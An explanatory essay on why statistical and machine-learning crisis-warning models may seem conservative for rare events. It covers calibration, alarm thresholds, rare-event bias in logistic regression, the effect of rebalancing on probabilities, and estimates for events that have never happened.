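# How machine-learning crisis warnings behave when the event is almost unprecedented

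## What does it mean for a warning model to be conservative?

A crisis-warning model is a computer program that estimates the probability of a war, mass killing, bank failure or other disaster in a given place and period. Its builders collect many years of records of countries, banks or weather stations and mark the cases in which the crisis happened. A statistical or machine-learning method then finds patterns that tended to come before the crisis, and the program applies them to the latest data.

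In most countries, in most years, no war breaks out, so the training data contain far more non-events than events. Many researchers expect this class imbalance to make the models conservative, meaning that they underrate the danger. But "conservative" has several senses, and a model can be conservative in one and alarmist in another.

### From country data to a probability

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) illustrates how such a model works. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run the project, which has published a global risk assessment every year since 2014. The project defines a mass killing as the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 civilians in a country within a year, by armed groups from the same country, because the victims belong to a particular group. The model covers only onsets, meaning the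 start of new mass killings rather than the continuation of existing ones.

The Early Warning Project's model uses more than 30 facts about each of 168 countries to estimate the probability that a new mass killing will begin there within two years. *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, the project's handout for the 2025–26 edition, lists these facts, which include infant mortality, population, coup attempts in the past five years, battle deaths, government censorship, bans on political parties and growth in income per head.

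The method is logistic regression, which works with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and a probability of 1.6%, the average in the 2024–25 assessment, is odds of about 1 to 61. Logistic regression treats the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the inputs:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

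Here p is the probability, the x's are the inputs, and the algorithm chooses the weights b to fit the historical record from 1960 onwards. The project's version also penalises large weights, to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Because the sum is the logarithm of the odds, each risk factor multiplies the odds, and a factor that adds 0.69 to the sum doubles them. For a country at average risk, one doubling raises the probability from 1.6% to about 3%. It takes six doublings to get past 50%, and few countries have that many warning signs at once.

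Other models forecast how bad a crisis will be. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a machine-learning system that the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University developed, estimates deaths in armed conflict month by month, up to three years ahead. In late 2025 PRIO (2025) published its estimates of battle deaths for 2026, including 4,300 in Sudan and 28,300 in Ukraine. These are point forecasts, which estimate the average outcome as a single number. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for each possible outcome, so a user can see the chance of more than, say, 10,000 deaths. Speakers at an EU workshop in March 2025 favored probabilistic forecasts, arguing that the harm from an escalation far exceeds the gain from an unexpectedly quiet year, and that a single number hides how likely the escalation is (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025, *The Future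 of Conflict Early Warning*).

A warning model's time horizon varies with the kind of output it produces. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a study of American and British intelligence needs, found that political instability scores cover the coming years, forecasts of uncertain outcomes such as elections cover the coming months, and models that locate troops or attacks cover the coming days or weeks.

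Who acts on these forecasts is harder to establish. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a progress report to one of its funders, names the British, German and Canadian governments as users of VIEWS, but adds that the team rarely learns how they use it because of political sensitivities. ESCWA, a UN regional commission, offers a version of VIEWS for Arab states, which its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* presents as a complement to the qualitative assessments that UN staff already make. In the United States, the Global Fragility Act of 2019 lists the Holocaust museum's ranking among the indicators for choosing priority countries. A survey of policymakers at the EU workshop found that most used quantitative data regularly but few had taken up AI tools. Forecasts may turn out to be most closely tied to action at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which is working with PRIO on a conflict index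 for releasing money before a food crisis, and on parametric insurance, which pays out when an index crosses an agreed value. Under such a contract, if the forecasts were systematically too low, the money would never be paid.

### How a calibrated model can stay silent

A probability becomes a warning only when someone sets an alarm threshold, the probability above which a forecast counts as an alarm. The Early Warning Project uses a rank instead. Its *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* counts the top 30 countries as high risk. In the project's tests on later years, about two out of three countries that went on to have a new mass killing were in that group. Suppose new mass killings begin in three of the 168 countries during the forecast period, and the top-30 rule does as well as it did in the tests.

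| | A mass killing began | None began |
|---|---|---|
| Warning (top 30) | 2 hits | 28 false alarms |
| No warning (other 138) | 1 miss | 137 correct silences |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event happens (here 3 of 168, or 1.8%). Recall is the share of events that the model flagged in advance (2 of 3, or 67%). Precision is the share of warnings followed by the event (2 of 30, or 7%). The false positive rate is the share of non-events that the model flagged (28 of 165, or 17%). Readers often mistake this rate for the share of warnings that were false, which here is 93%.

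Two further terms describe the probabilities before anyone sets a threshold. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to other cases. A model that gave all 168 countries the base rate of 1.8% would be calibrated on average but have no discrimination.

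Suppose a model gives each of the top 30 countries a probability of 6.7% and each of the other 138 a probability of 0.7%. If the pattern in the table recurs over many periods, this model is perfectly calibrated, because 2 in 30 is 6.7% and 1 in 138 is 0.7%. It also discriminates, because it gives the higher probability to the countries where most of the killings begin. But a user with a threshold of 50% would never get a warning, so recall would be zero. The user might not notice, because never warning is correct in 165 cases out of 168, or 98%, while the top-30 rule, which catches two killings out of three, is correct in only 83%.

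These probabilities are sound. No country reaches 50% because the inputs do not identify any group of countries in which a mass killing is more likely than not. Calibrated probabilities must also average out at the base rate, which limits how many countries could reach 50%. With an average of 1.6% over 168 countries, they add up to 2.7, so at most five countries could reach 50%, and then only if all the others were close to zero. In the 2024–25 assessment, only Chad, Sudan, Burma and Pakistan passed 10%. A year later, India ranked fourth in the world, and first among countries without a mass killing under way, with a probability of 7.5%, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*.

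### The assumption and its holders

Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, forecast the onset of armed conflict three and six months ahead, using monthly counts of arrests, protests, purges and similar events that software extracts from news reports in more than 60 countries. Onsets are 1% of the observations in the conflict dataset they cite. They state the assumption most directly when they write that the predominance of peaceful cases "can bias probability estimates downward in traditional statistical models", a point they credit to a 2001 paper by the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng. Their example, however, concerns a different problem. A model that forecasts no conflict for two years scores well if none occurs, without having shown that it could forecast one. This problem comes from the scoring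 and would arise even if every probability were right.

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues report in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* that the most commonly used statistical models fail to predict most civil war onsets in data not used to fit them. A model can miss an onset because it assigns it a low probability or because the threshold for a warning is high.

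Machine learning has a third form of conservatism. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) shows mathematically that a simple neural network begins training by learning the best single answer it could give without using the input. When one class of examples is more common, that answer leans towards the common class, and the network at first gets the rare class wrong. This result describes early training and does not by itself imply that a fully trained network leans the same way.

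Some modellers act on the assumption in advance by rebalancing their training data, which means changing the mix or weight of events and non-events so that events count for more. *Catching the Trigger*, from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, describes models of military disputes between pairs of states, month by month, from 1995 to 2014. Peaceful months vastly outnumbered months with conflict, so the modellers discarded peaceful months until half of the remaining 9,736 cases were conflicts.

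Goldsmith and Butcher (2017), who assessed a set of genocide forecasts for 2011 to 2015, expected the reverse, writing that the rarity of genocide makes "a large number of false positives very likely". The two expectations are compatible. In the example above, the same probabilities yield 28 false alarms under the top-30 rule and three misses at a threshold of 50%.

### Four things "conservative" can mean

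In the most literal sense, a conservative model gives probabilities that are too low. For example, events that it rates at 2% might happen 4% of the time. This is a failure of calibration, and it is what Soltani and her co-authors mean by a downward bias. Small-sample bias in logistic regression is one possible cause. The 2024–25 mass-killing assessment allows a rough check. Its average risk of 1.6% across 168 countries implies 2.7 new mass killings in two years. The Early Warning Project also says that about 1.4% of countries see a new one in any given year, which would make 4.7 in two years and would suggest that the model's probabilities are too low. But the same document elsewhere gives the average as one or two countries a year, or two to four in two years, which is consistent with 2.7. With counts this small, comparing averages reveals little about whether the model is biased.

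A model can also seem conservative because it raises few alarms at a given threshold. The threshold may be the only cause, as with the calibrated model whose predictions never reach 50%. Lowering the threshold fixes this without changing the model, and how low to go depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. A lower threshold doesn't help a model with poor discrimination, because it will just flag more of the wrong countries.

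When a model forecasts death tolls, "conservative" usually means that its forecasts stay too close to the usual level and understate the extremes. PRIO says its forecasts "tend to err on the conservative side". It estimates 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, compared with 59,600 recorded in 2025 up to the time of the forecast. The lower figure is not necessarily a mistake, since the model allows for the possibility that the war ends. A forecaster who gave roughly even chances to immediate peace and to another year like 2025 would get an average near 30,000, even though the true toll was unlikely to be close to that. Forecasts that stay close to the usual level also overpredict when a period is unusually quiet, so this kind of conservatism is not the same as a general tendency to underpredict.

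Finally, a model can be conservative because it reacts slowly. It may be well calibrated for the period its data covers but not for current conditions. Its forecasts will then be too low when a war begins and too high when one winds down. The mass-killing assessment for 2024 and 2025 used data up to the end of 2023 and came out in December 2024, when half of the forecast period had passed. Its estimates therefore did not reflect the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria or the large-scale violence against protesters in Bangladesh, both in 2024. VIEWS updates every month, and its forecasts can change quickly. Its 2026 forecast for Sudan more than doubled in a single month, though it was still below the 7,200 deaths recorded there in 2025.

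A single forecast can be conservative in one sense but not in another. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with a rival model, ShapeFinder, along the border of Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The map of deaths that VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's map, so it was conservative in the sense of staying close to the recent past. But VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares of the map, while ShapeFinder predicted 8 such squares and there were actually 7. With seven deaths as the alarm threshold, VIEWS would have raised far too many alarms.

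### Three degrees of rarity

How rare an event is depends heavily on how one defines it. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) tests a forecasting model on August 2024 to July 2025, when 77 countries, or 40% of the total, had at least one death from armed conflict. Conflict deaths in a country are therefore not a rare event. Rarity depends just as much on whether one counts every month an event continues or only the month it begins. Soltani and colleagues collected serious travel warnings from the US State Department for 2012 to 2023. A warning was in force in 30% of their 8,680 monthly observations of countries, but a new warning began in only 1.4%.

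That 1.4% still amounts to 123 new warnings, and the dispute data from The Hague contain 830 onsets. Events are a small share of the cases in such data, but a model has a hundred or several hundred examples to learn from. When the modellers in The Hague discarded peaceful months, the share of conflicts rose to half, but the number of onsets stayed at 830. Rebalancing changes the share of events without adding information about how disputes begin.

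Often there are far fewer examples. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that most collections of data on geopolitical crises hold dozens or hundreds of samples at best, while a modeller would like tens of thousands. Narrower questions leave even fewer. Wars in previously peaceful countries are a small subset of all wars, and Schvitz and colleagues report that machine learning struggles with them. With only a handful of cases, chance can greatly affect the result. The random error in a count of independent events is roughly the square root of the count, or about 3% of the total for 830 events and 50% for four. Wars tend to cluster in time and place, so they are not independent, and the real uncertainty is larger.

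Some of the events that officials most want to be warned about have never happened. The examples in Balakrishnan and colleagues include a North Korean nuclear launch towards Seoul. Its observed frequency is zero, which is what one would expect if the event were impossible, but also if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year. Whether a model errs on the low side, and in which of the four senses, may depend on whether there are hundreds of past cases, a handful, or none.

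## Does rarity itself push estimated probabilities down?

Soltani and colleagues took their claim of a downward bias from *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, in which King and Zeng (2001) warned that logistic regression can "sharply underestimate the probability of rare events". Their data covered pairs of countries in each year since the Second World War. Of the 303,814 cases, 1,042, or 0.34%, were at war. King and Zeng identified two errors that make estimated probabilities too low. But the size of these errors depends on the number of wars in the data, and hardly at all on the number of peaceful cases.

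### Why few events distort the fit

King and Zeng first illustrate the problem with a hypothetical set of country pairs, ranked by an index of tension, in which hundreds of thousands are at peace and only five are at war. The peaceful pairs show almost exactly how high the index can go in peacetime, but five wars reveal little about how low it can be when countries go to war. The lowest reading among the five cannot be below the lowest at which war is possible, and it will usually be well above it. A boundary that separates war from peace in the sample therefore tends to sit too high on the index, and dangerous cases just below it get too low a probability.

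A small calculation shows the same effect. Suppose the index follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in peacetime and on d in wartime. War and peace are then equally likely where the index equals

ln((1 − p) / p) / d + d/2

where p is the base rate. With p = 0.34% and d = 2, that point is 3.8. With few wars, the estimate of d is uncertain. Suppose it comes out at 1.5 in half of all samples and 2.5 in the other half, which is right on average. The boundary is then 4.5 in half the samples and 3.5 in the rest, an average of 4.0, which is too high. The error comes from dividing by an uncertain number.

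King and Zeng also derived an approximate formula for the error in b₀, the constant term of the regression, which sets the general level of risk. It applies to a model with one risk factor whose weight is already known:

average error in b₀ ≈ (p − 0.5) / (n p (1 − p))

Here n is the number of cases, so np is the expected number of events, k. When events are rare, p − 0.5 is close to −0.5 and 1 − p is close to 1, so the formula simplifies to about −1/(2k). This is an error in the logarithm of the odds.

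| Number of events (k) | Error in the log-odds | Odds too low by about |
|---|---|---|
| 1,042 | −0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 123 | −0.004 | 0.4% |
| 20 | −0.025 | 2.5% |
| 5 | −0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 40% |

King and Zeng call the approximation very rough, and it is even less reliable in the last row. When samples contain one event on average, about 37% contain none, and the estimated log-odds for those samples are minus infinity.

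The formula no longer includes the number of cases, so twenty events produce the same error among 1,000 cases as among 100,000, although the class imbalance is a hundred times greater in the second sample. Allison (2012) makes this point in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* to researchers who worry about small percentages. In his examples, 20 events among 1,000 cases are a problem, 200 among 10,000 may be acceptable, and 2,000 among 100,000 are plenty, though the base rate is 2% in all three samples. He also cites a rule of thumb of at least ten events for each weight the model estimates, and he told a student with two events among 214 cases that sometimes you have to give up.

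By this measure, many crisis datasets are large enough. Soltani and colleagues counted 123 new travel warnings, and with that many events the estimated odds would be about 0.4% too low. With the 830 dispute onsets in the HCSS data, they would be 0.06% too low. A model with dozens of risk factors has to estimate more weights from the same events, so its errors will be larger than those calculated with the formula.

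King and Zeng report much larger figures from their simulations, but these measure the difference between ordinary logistic regression and their preferred method, not the error of either, and the preferred method has a bias of its own. With 20,000 cases and a base rate of 0.15%, or about 30 events, the two methods differed by 53.5 percentage points in the estimated effect of a risk factor. With 500 cases and a base rate of 1.1%, or five or six events, they differed by 332 points. King and Zeng concluded that no sample is large enough if the events are rare enough.

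### The second error: treating an estimate as a fact

The other error is to calculate a probability from estimated weights as if they were known exactly. Suppose a model puts the risk of war at 1%, but the true odds are equally likely to be double or half the estimate. Doubling the odds gives a risk of about 2%, and halving them gives 0.5%. The average is 1.24%, so 1% is too low. Doubling adds more than halving takes away because a small probability has much more room to rise than to fall.

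King and Zeng allow for this with a correction that they add to the estimated risk, r:

C = (0.5 − r) × r × (1 − r) × V

V is the variance of the estimated log-odds, so the correction C grows with uncertainty. For a risk of 1% and a standard error of 0.69, which corresponds to doubling or halving the odds, C is 0.23 percentage points, almost the same as in the example. The correction is negative for risks above 50%, so it pulls estimates towards 50% from both sides and raises them for rare events.

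### Why ordinary logistic regression gets the average right

The argument so far suggests that the forecasts of an ordinary logistic regression should add up to too few events. They do not. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, point to a property of maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, which chooses the weights that make the observed record most probable. To find the best constant term, the method requires that

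sum of (outcome − predicted probability) = 0

where the outcome is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. The average predicted probability in the training data therefore equals the observed share of events, however rare they are.

The usual remedies for small-sample bias break this equality. The best known is Firth's correction, a penalty that reduces the bias in the weights. It also handles separation, in which a risk factor perfectly divides events from non-events and the ordinary estimates become infinite. King and Zeng found that their bias correction for the weights gave almost the same numbers as Firth's.

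Puhr and colleagues demonstrate the side effect with 105 cases and a single yes-or-no risk factor. Among the 100 cases without the risk factor there were five events, and among the five cases with it there was one. Ordinary logistic regression gives the observed shares, 5% and 20%, and the average prediction is 6 in 105, or 5.71%. In a table this simple, Firth's correction amounts to adding half a case to each of the four cells:

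| | Events | Non-events | Ordinary estimate | Firth's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the risk factor | 5 | 95 | 5% | 5.5 / 101 = 5.4% |
| With the risk factor | 1 | 4 | 20% | 1.5 / 6 = 25% |
| Average over the 105 cases | | | 5.71% | 6.38% |

Half of the imaginary cases are events, compared with fewer than 6% of the real ones, so the average prediction rises to 6.38%, which is too high by 11.6% in relative terms. The number of imaginary cases grows with the number of weights. In a model with ten risk factors and a constant, Firth's correction in effect adds 5.5 events and 5.5 non-events. If the real data contain 25 events among 500 cases, this raises the average prediction from 5% to 5.97%, a relative overestimate of 19.4%. Puhr and colleagues found the same overestimate in a simulation of that size.

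King and Zeng's preferred estimator starts with corrected weights and then adds C. Puhr and colleagues prove that the values of C sum to exactly the excess that Firth's correction has already introduced, so adding them doubles the upward bias. In the small table, the average would rise to 7.04%. King and Zeng knew that subtracting C would remove the bias, but they added it because that reduced the typical error for an individual case. Their simulations had only one risk factor. Puhr and colleagues simulated 45 settings with ten risk factors and found that King and Zeng's estimator had the worst bias and the largest typical error in almost all of them. A simple alternative is to keep Firth's weights and refit only the constant, which restores the average in the small table to 5.71%.

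The two papers are compatible because King and Zeng's formula describes the log-odds, while Puhr and colleagues address the probability. In a model with no risk factors, the estimated probability is k/n, the number of events divided by the number of cases. Suppose the true risk is 5 in 1,000, and half of all samples of 1,000 cases contain three events while the other half contain seven. The average estimate is exactly 5 in 1,000, so the estimated probability is unbiased. The log-odds are biased downward, and their average converts back to a probability of only 4.6 in 1,000, because the logarithm falls more from five to three than it rises from five to seven. An agency that adds up forecasts to plan for the expected number of crises needs the probabilities to be right, so the bias in the log-odds is harmless for that purpose.

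When a model includes risk factors, its average forecast can be correct while individual forecasts are wrong. King and Zeng noticed that when the constant is too low, the weight on the risk factor tends to be too high, which keeps the average in line. Puhr and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with the calibration slope, which is 1 when a rise in the model's log-odds matches an equal rise in the true log-odds. With 25 events among 500 cases and ten moderately useful risk factors, the slope for ordinary logistic regression was 0.43. With so few events, the forecasts were too spread out, with low risks estimated too low and high risks too high. Such a model would give exaggerated probabilities to the countries at the top of a risk ranking.

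Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, did the opposite. Its slope in the same setting was 1.28, so it overstated low risks and understated high ones. It also had the smallest typical error in all but one setting. The Early Warning Project penalises large weights too. Such a penalty can make a model's highest forecasts too low, but the modeller chooses to accept this in exchange for more stable estimates.

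### What rebalancing does to a probability

Many modellers try to counter the supposed bias by rebalancing. Undersampling discards non-events until the classes are closer in size, and oversampling copies events. SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique of 2002, creates artificial events at random points between a real event and a similar real one. Class weights leave the data unchanged but make errors on events count for more during training.

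All of these methods raise the apparent base rate, and a model that learns from the result gives probabilities for a world in which events are common. The remedy is prior correction, which converts the probabilities back. If p is the true base rate and s is the share of events after rebalancing, then

true odds = reported odds × [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [s / (1 − s)]

King and Zeng's war data contain 291 peaceful cases for every war. If a model is trained on equal numbers of each, its estimated odds of war are 291 times too high. A true risk of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, is then estimated at odds of about 2.9 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

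| True risk | Risk reported after half-and-half training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.34% | 50% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 10% | 97% |

The second row shows why rebalancing seems to fix the problem of missed events. Raising an alarm whenever the rebalanced model reports more than 50% is the same as raising one whenever a calibrated model reports more than 0.34%. Lowering the calibrated model's alarm threshold would catch the same extra events without distorting the probabilities.

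King and Zeng themselves recommended a form of undersampling, but their reason was to spare researchers from collecting detailed data on hundreds of thousands of uneventful cases. Each extra non-event adds less information once non-events outnumber events, so they advised keeping every event and usually no more than two to five times as many non-events. Their scheme requires the correction, which for logistic regression changes only the constant term. They show that the same adjustment works for a neural network with a logistic output.

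Modellers also need to correct for class weights, though they do not always realise it. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 systematic review, describes a suicide model with weights of 124/125 for people who died and 1/125 for everyone else. In a logistic regression, such weights multiply the predicted odds by 124, turning a true risk of 1% into an estimate of 56%. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 design for hospital monitoring, rejects oversampling because it would distort the base rate, but then gives each event a weight of 22, which has the same effect on the training objective as including each event 22 times.

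Prior correction works only if the model's probabilities are right for the rebalanced data, and a random forest's often aren't. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the data by one risk factter after another. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, used random forests to predict wildfires in part of Alberta, where only 0.06% of the training cases (each a ten-kilometre square on a given day) had a fire. They undersampled, applied the correction and added up the predicted fires. The totals varied with settings that should have made no difference, and the highest was more than 40% above the lowest.

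One reason is that the correction formula magnifies small differences between predictions close to 100%. In a simulation, two random forests that differed only in how many risk factors they considered at each split had highest predictions of 95.2% and 98.4%, which the formula changed to 37.3% and 64.9%. Phelps and colleagues advise learning the correction by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes instead.

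### The evidence from medicine

Most direct tests of rebalancing come from medicine, where doctors act on estimated risks. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) summarises simulations of logistic regression that van den Goorbergh and colleagues published in 2022. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all led to strong overestimates of risk and did not improve discrimination. They caught more events, but lowering the threshold would have caught as many. In 2025 Carriero and colleagues extended the simulations to machine-learning methods. In every scenario, models trained on the original data were at least as well calibrated as those trained on rebalanced data, and recalibrating the rebalanced models did not always correct their estimates.

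Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (*Tipping the Balance*, 2026) repeated the test on ten real medical datasets with 605,842 patients. They measured discrimination by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random event above a random non-event. Oversampling lowered the AUC by 0.002 and SMOTE lowered it by 0.01, while the effect of undersampling was indistinguishable from zero. Calibration generally worsened.

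Their results can also be used to check the prior-correction formula. For each model they report a calibration intercept, which is roughly the error in the log-odds. For four of the models, the table shows this error as the factor by which the predicted odds were too high.

| Model and outcome (share of events) | Formula | No rebalancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
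| Logistic regression, coronary disease (11.1%) | 8.0 | 0.95 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Neural network, diabetes (13.9%) | 6.2 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Boosted trees, undiagnosed diabetes (4.0%) | 24 | 1.2 | 31 | 26 | 6.1 |
| Boosted trees, death in intensive care (4.6%) | 21 | 1.05 | 24 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The distortion is close to what the formula predicts for logistic regression and the neural network. The same is true after undersampling for both sets of boosted trees, which are decision trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. In the intensive-care model, oversampling and SMOTE caused much less distortion, probably because flexible trees can confine copied or artificial events to small branches and leave their other predictions almost unchanged.

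Intharah and colleagues ran a broader comparison, testing six learning methods on 106 datasets from many fields. SMOTE raised the G-mean, a score that is high only when a model both catches events and avoids false alarms, in 83.5% of the 636 pairings of method and dataset. It improved the AUC in only 49.7% of them, and it worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, in 74%. For random forests and boosted trees, choosing a better threshold beat SMOTE even on the G-mean.

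Such results had been easy to miss because none of the 71 earlier empirical studies that Intharah and colleagues audited reported a measure of calibration. Some reported successes of rebalancing are also artefacts of faulty testing. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE rebalance the whole dataset before setting aside the test cases, so artificial events built from test cases end up in the training data. When other researchers corrected this mistake in more than 20 studies of premature birth, the near-perfect scores fell sharply.

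### The case for rebalancing

Intharah and colleagues treat a 2019 study by György Kovács as the main independent evidence for rebalancing. Kovács compared 85 ways of creating artificial events on 104 datasets. With SMOTE, the average AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees. These are gains in discrimination, which changing a threshold could not produce. However, Kovács did not test strong ensembles such as boosted trees, and later studies found little or no gain for them.

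Liu (2026) argues in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that for random forests and boosted trees the harm from SMOTE is small and often worth accepting. Across five datasets, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies rose from 5.2 to 6.1 percentage points, while the AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.867. Class weights raised the gap only to 5.8 points. Recalibrating the SMOTE models on held-out data cut the gap to 2.1 points, below the level without rebalancing, but the gain in AUC disappeared. Prior correction did not work for SMOTE, because artificial events change what a typical event looks like as well as how common events are.

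Four of Liu's five datasets had only two to three non-events per event, so rebalancing could cause little distortion. The fifth had 70 non-events per event and just 34 events. In that dataset, SMOTE raised the gap only from 0.8 to 1.9 points, but undersampling raised it to 39.5. Liu attributes this increase mainly to undersampling leaving only about 50 training cases. A comparison model also trained on about 50 cases did equally badly, but half of its cases were events too, so the test cannot separate the effect of a small sample from that of a false base rate.

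Singh (2026) offers a defence from finance that is closer to crisis warning. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* ranks 350 American stocks by the chance that a statistical test will soon flag their prices as explosive. Such onsets occur in 0.4% to 1.4% of cases, depending on how far ahead the forecast looks. For forecasts ten days ahead, training on a small subset with equal numbers of onsets and non-onsets ranked the stocks better than training on all the data. The full-data model already gave onsets extra weight, and Singh explains the result by arguing that an even split makes the best use of a limited number of cases under such weights. The study therefore compares two forms of rebalancing, and it tests ranking rather than calibrated probabilities. With a threshold chosen on separate data, the system flagged 42.5% of episodes in advance,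 with 1.64 false alerts per stock per year.

A distorted probability scale need not matter for a warning system that publishes only a ranking, such as the Early Warning Project's top-30 list, because prior correction raises or lowers every probability without changing the order. The distortion does matter when the probabilities are used to estimate an expected death toll, set the terms of an insurance contract, or weigh the consequences of acting against those of doing nothing.

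### Boosted trees and neural networks without rebalancing

Boosted trees and neural networks usually learn by minimising log loss, the same quantity that maximum likelihood minimises in logistic regression. If such a model can shift all its log-odds up or down together, then at the minimum its average prediction must equal the share of events in the training data. Stopping the training early or adding penalties can make the two differ, but class imbalance alone does not. *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, a 2025 paper on medical prediction, nevertheless states that models trained on imbalanced data tend to underestimate the probability of the rarer outcome.

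The models that Andersen and colleagues trained on unaltered data did not consistently underestimate probabilities. For undiagnosed diabetes, which had a base rate of 4%, the odds were about a fifth too high from one set of boosted trees, about 9% too high from the neural network, and about a fifth too low from AutoGluon, which combines several kinds of model. These datasets contain far more events than most crisis data, with about 1,800 in the diabetes set alone. Andersen and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to very small and highly imbalanced datasets.

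Boosted trees have a different weakness. In Liu's tests without rebalancing, their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for random forests. The gap grew from 6.1 to 12.5 points as boosting rounds rose from 10 to 500. Liu attributes it to overconfidence, which pushes predictions towards 0 and 1. If so, boosted trees' forecasts would be too low for quiet countries and too high for countries in visible trouble.

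Most of the evidence on large neural networks comes from image recognition with many categories, some of them rare. Intharah and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which networks trained on such imbalanced data were more overconfident than networks trained on balanced data, even after partial rebalancing. Other researchers got good results by training most of the network on the original, imbalanced data and rebalancing only the final layer. This suggests that imbalance mainly affects the final layer, which turns what the network has learned into a choice of category.

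Single decision trees can even overestimate the probability of rare events. Phelps and colleagues simulated datasets of a million cases and grew each tree until it made no errors on its training data. When events made up about half of the cases, the average prediction was almost exactly right. It was 19% too high at a base rate of 6%, 23% too high at 2%, and 16% too high at 0.2%. The excess shrank to about 4% when the risk factors followed bell curves, and they did not find a full explanation for it. In their wildfire data, however, when random forests considered only a few risk factors at each split, a version written in the programming language R predicted far fewer fires than broke out, and far fewer than a Python version of the same model.

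## What can a model say about an event with no precedent?

The methods compared so far all learn from events. If the training data contain no events, a model that fits the data well will estimate a probability at or near zero for every country in every year. This holds whatever the inputs are, because no pattern in them preceded an event in the training data.

### Eighty years without the event

Suppose a disaster has not happened in 80 years of records and its probability, p, is the same each year. The chance of 80 quiet years is then (1 − p)⁸⁰. The maximum-likelihood estimate of p is 0, which makes that chance 100%. But the chance is still 92% if p is 0.1%, and 45% if p is 1%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely if p is 0.1% as if it is 1%, and almost equally likely if p is 0.1% or 0.01%.

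To get an estimate above zero, a forecaster needs a prior, which is an assumption about p made before looking at the record. Laplace's rule assumes that all values of p are equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the data, so the estimate is 1/82. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, adds half of each and gives 0.5/81. Firth's correction uses Jeffreys' prior as its penalty, as *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models* (2023) explains.

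A forecaster can also calculate an upper bound, the highest p at which a record with so few events would still have a 5% chance of occurring. With no events in n years, this bound is close to 3/n.

| Method | No event in 80 years | One event in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 1.25% a year |
| Jeffreys' prior | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 95% upper bound | 3.7% | 5.8% |

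Laplace's estimate is twice Jeffreys', although both use the same record, and other priors change the estimate much more. A forecaster who starts at 0.1%, as firmly as if 1,000 earlier years had contained one event, ends at 1 in 1,080, or 0.09%, which is about one-thirteenth of Laplace's estimate. When the record contains no events, the prior determines the estimate, and the data only rule out high values.

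Any event that can happen has a probability above zero, but the standard priors can easily overestimate it. An agency that applied Laplace's rule to 100 unrelated disasters, none of which had occurred in 80 years, would expect about 1.2 of them a year.

### When one event looks perfectly predictable

If the record contains a single event, a model with many inputs can often distinguish it perfectly from every non-event, which statisticians call separation. Suppose the only crisis in 80 years came in the only year with a coup attempt. Crises then occurred in 100% of years with a coup attempt and 0% of other years. Logistic regression can match those rates only with infinite weights, because finite log-odds never give a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Larger weights always fit slightly better, so the algorithm keeps increasing them until it reaches a built-in limit.

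The software then prints finite numbers that *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) describes as "mere artefacts". In an example from *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026), the weight on an input named "userfee" was 15.98, which would multiply the odds by almost nine million. Its standard error was 602.91 and its p-value 0.98, so a researcher who did not recognise the problem might conclude that the input had no effect.

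Separation becomes less common as samples grow. In simulations for *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on drug-dose trials, it occurred in 18% of samples of 49 cases, 3% of samples of 98, and no samples of 490. It can still occur in large datasets. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation* reports infinite estimates in a dataset with about 5.5 million observations and 37 inputs.

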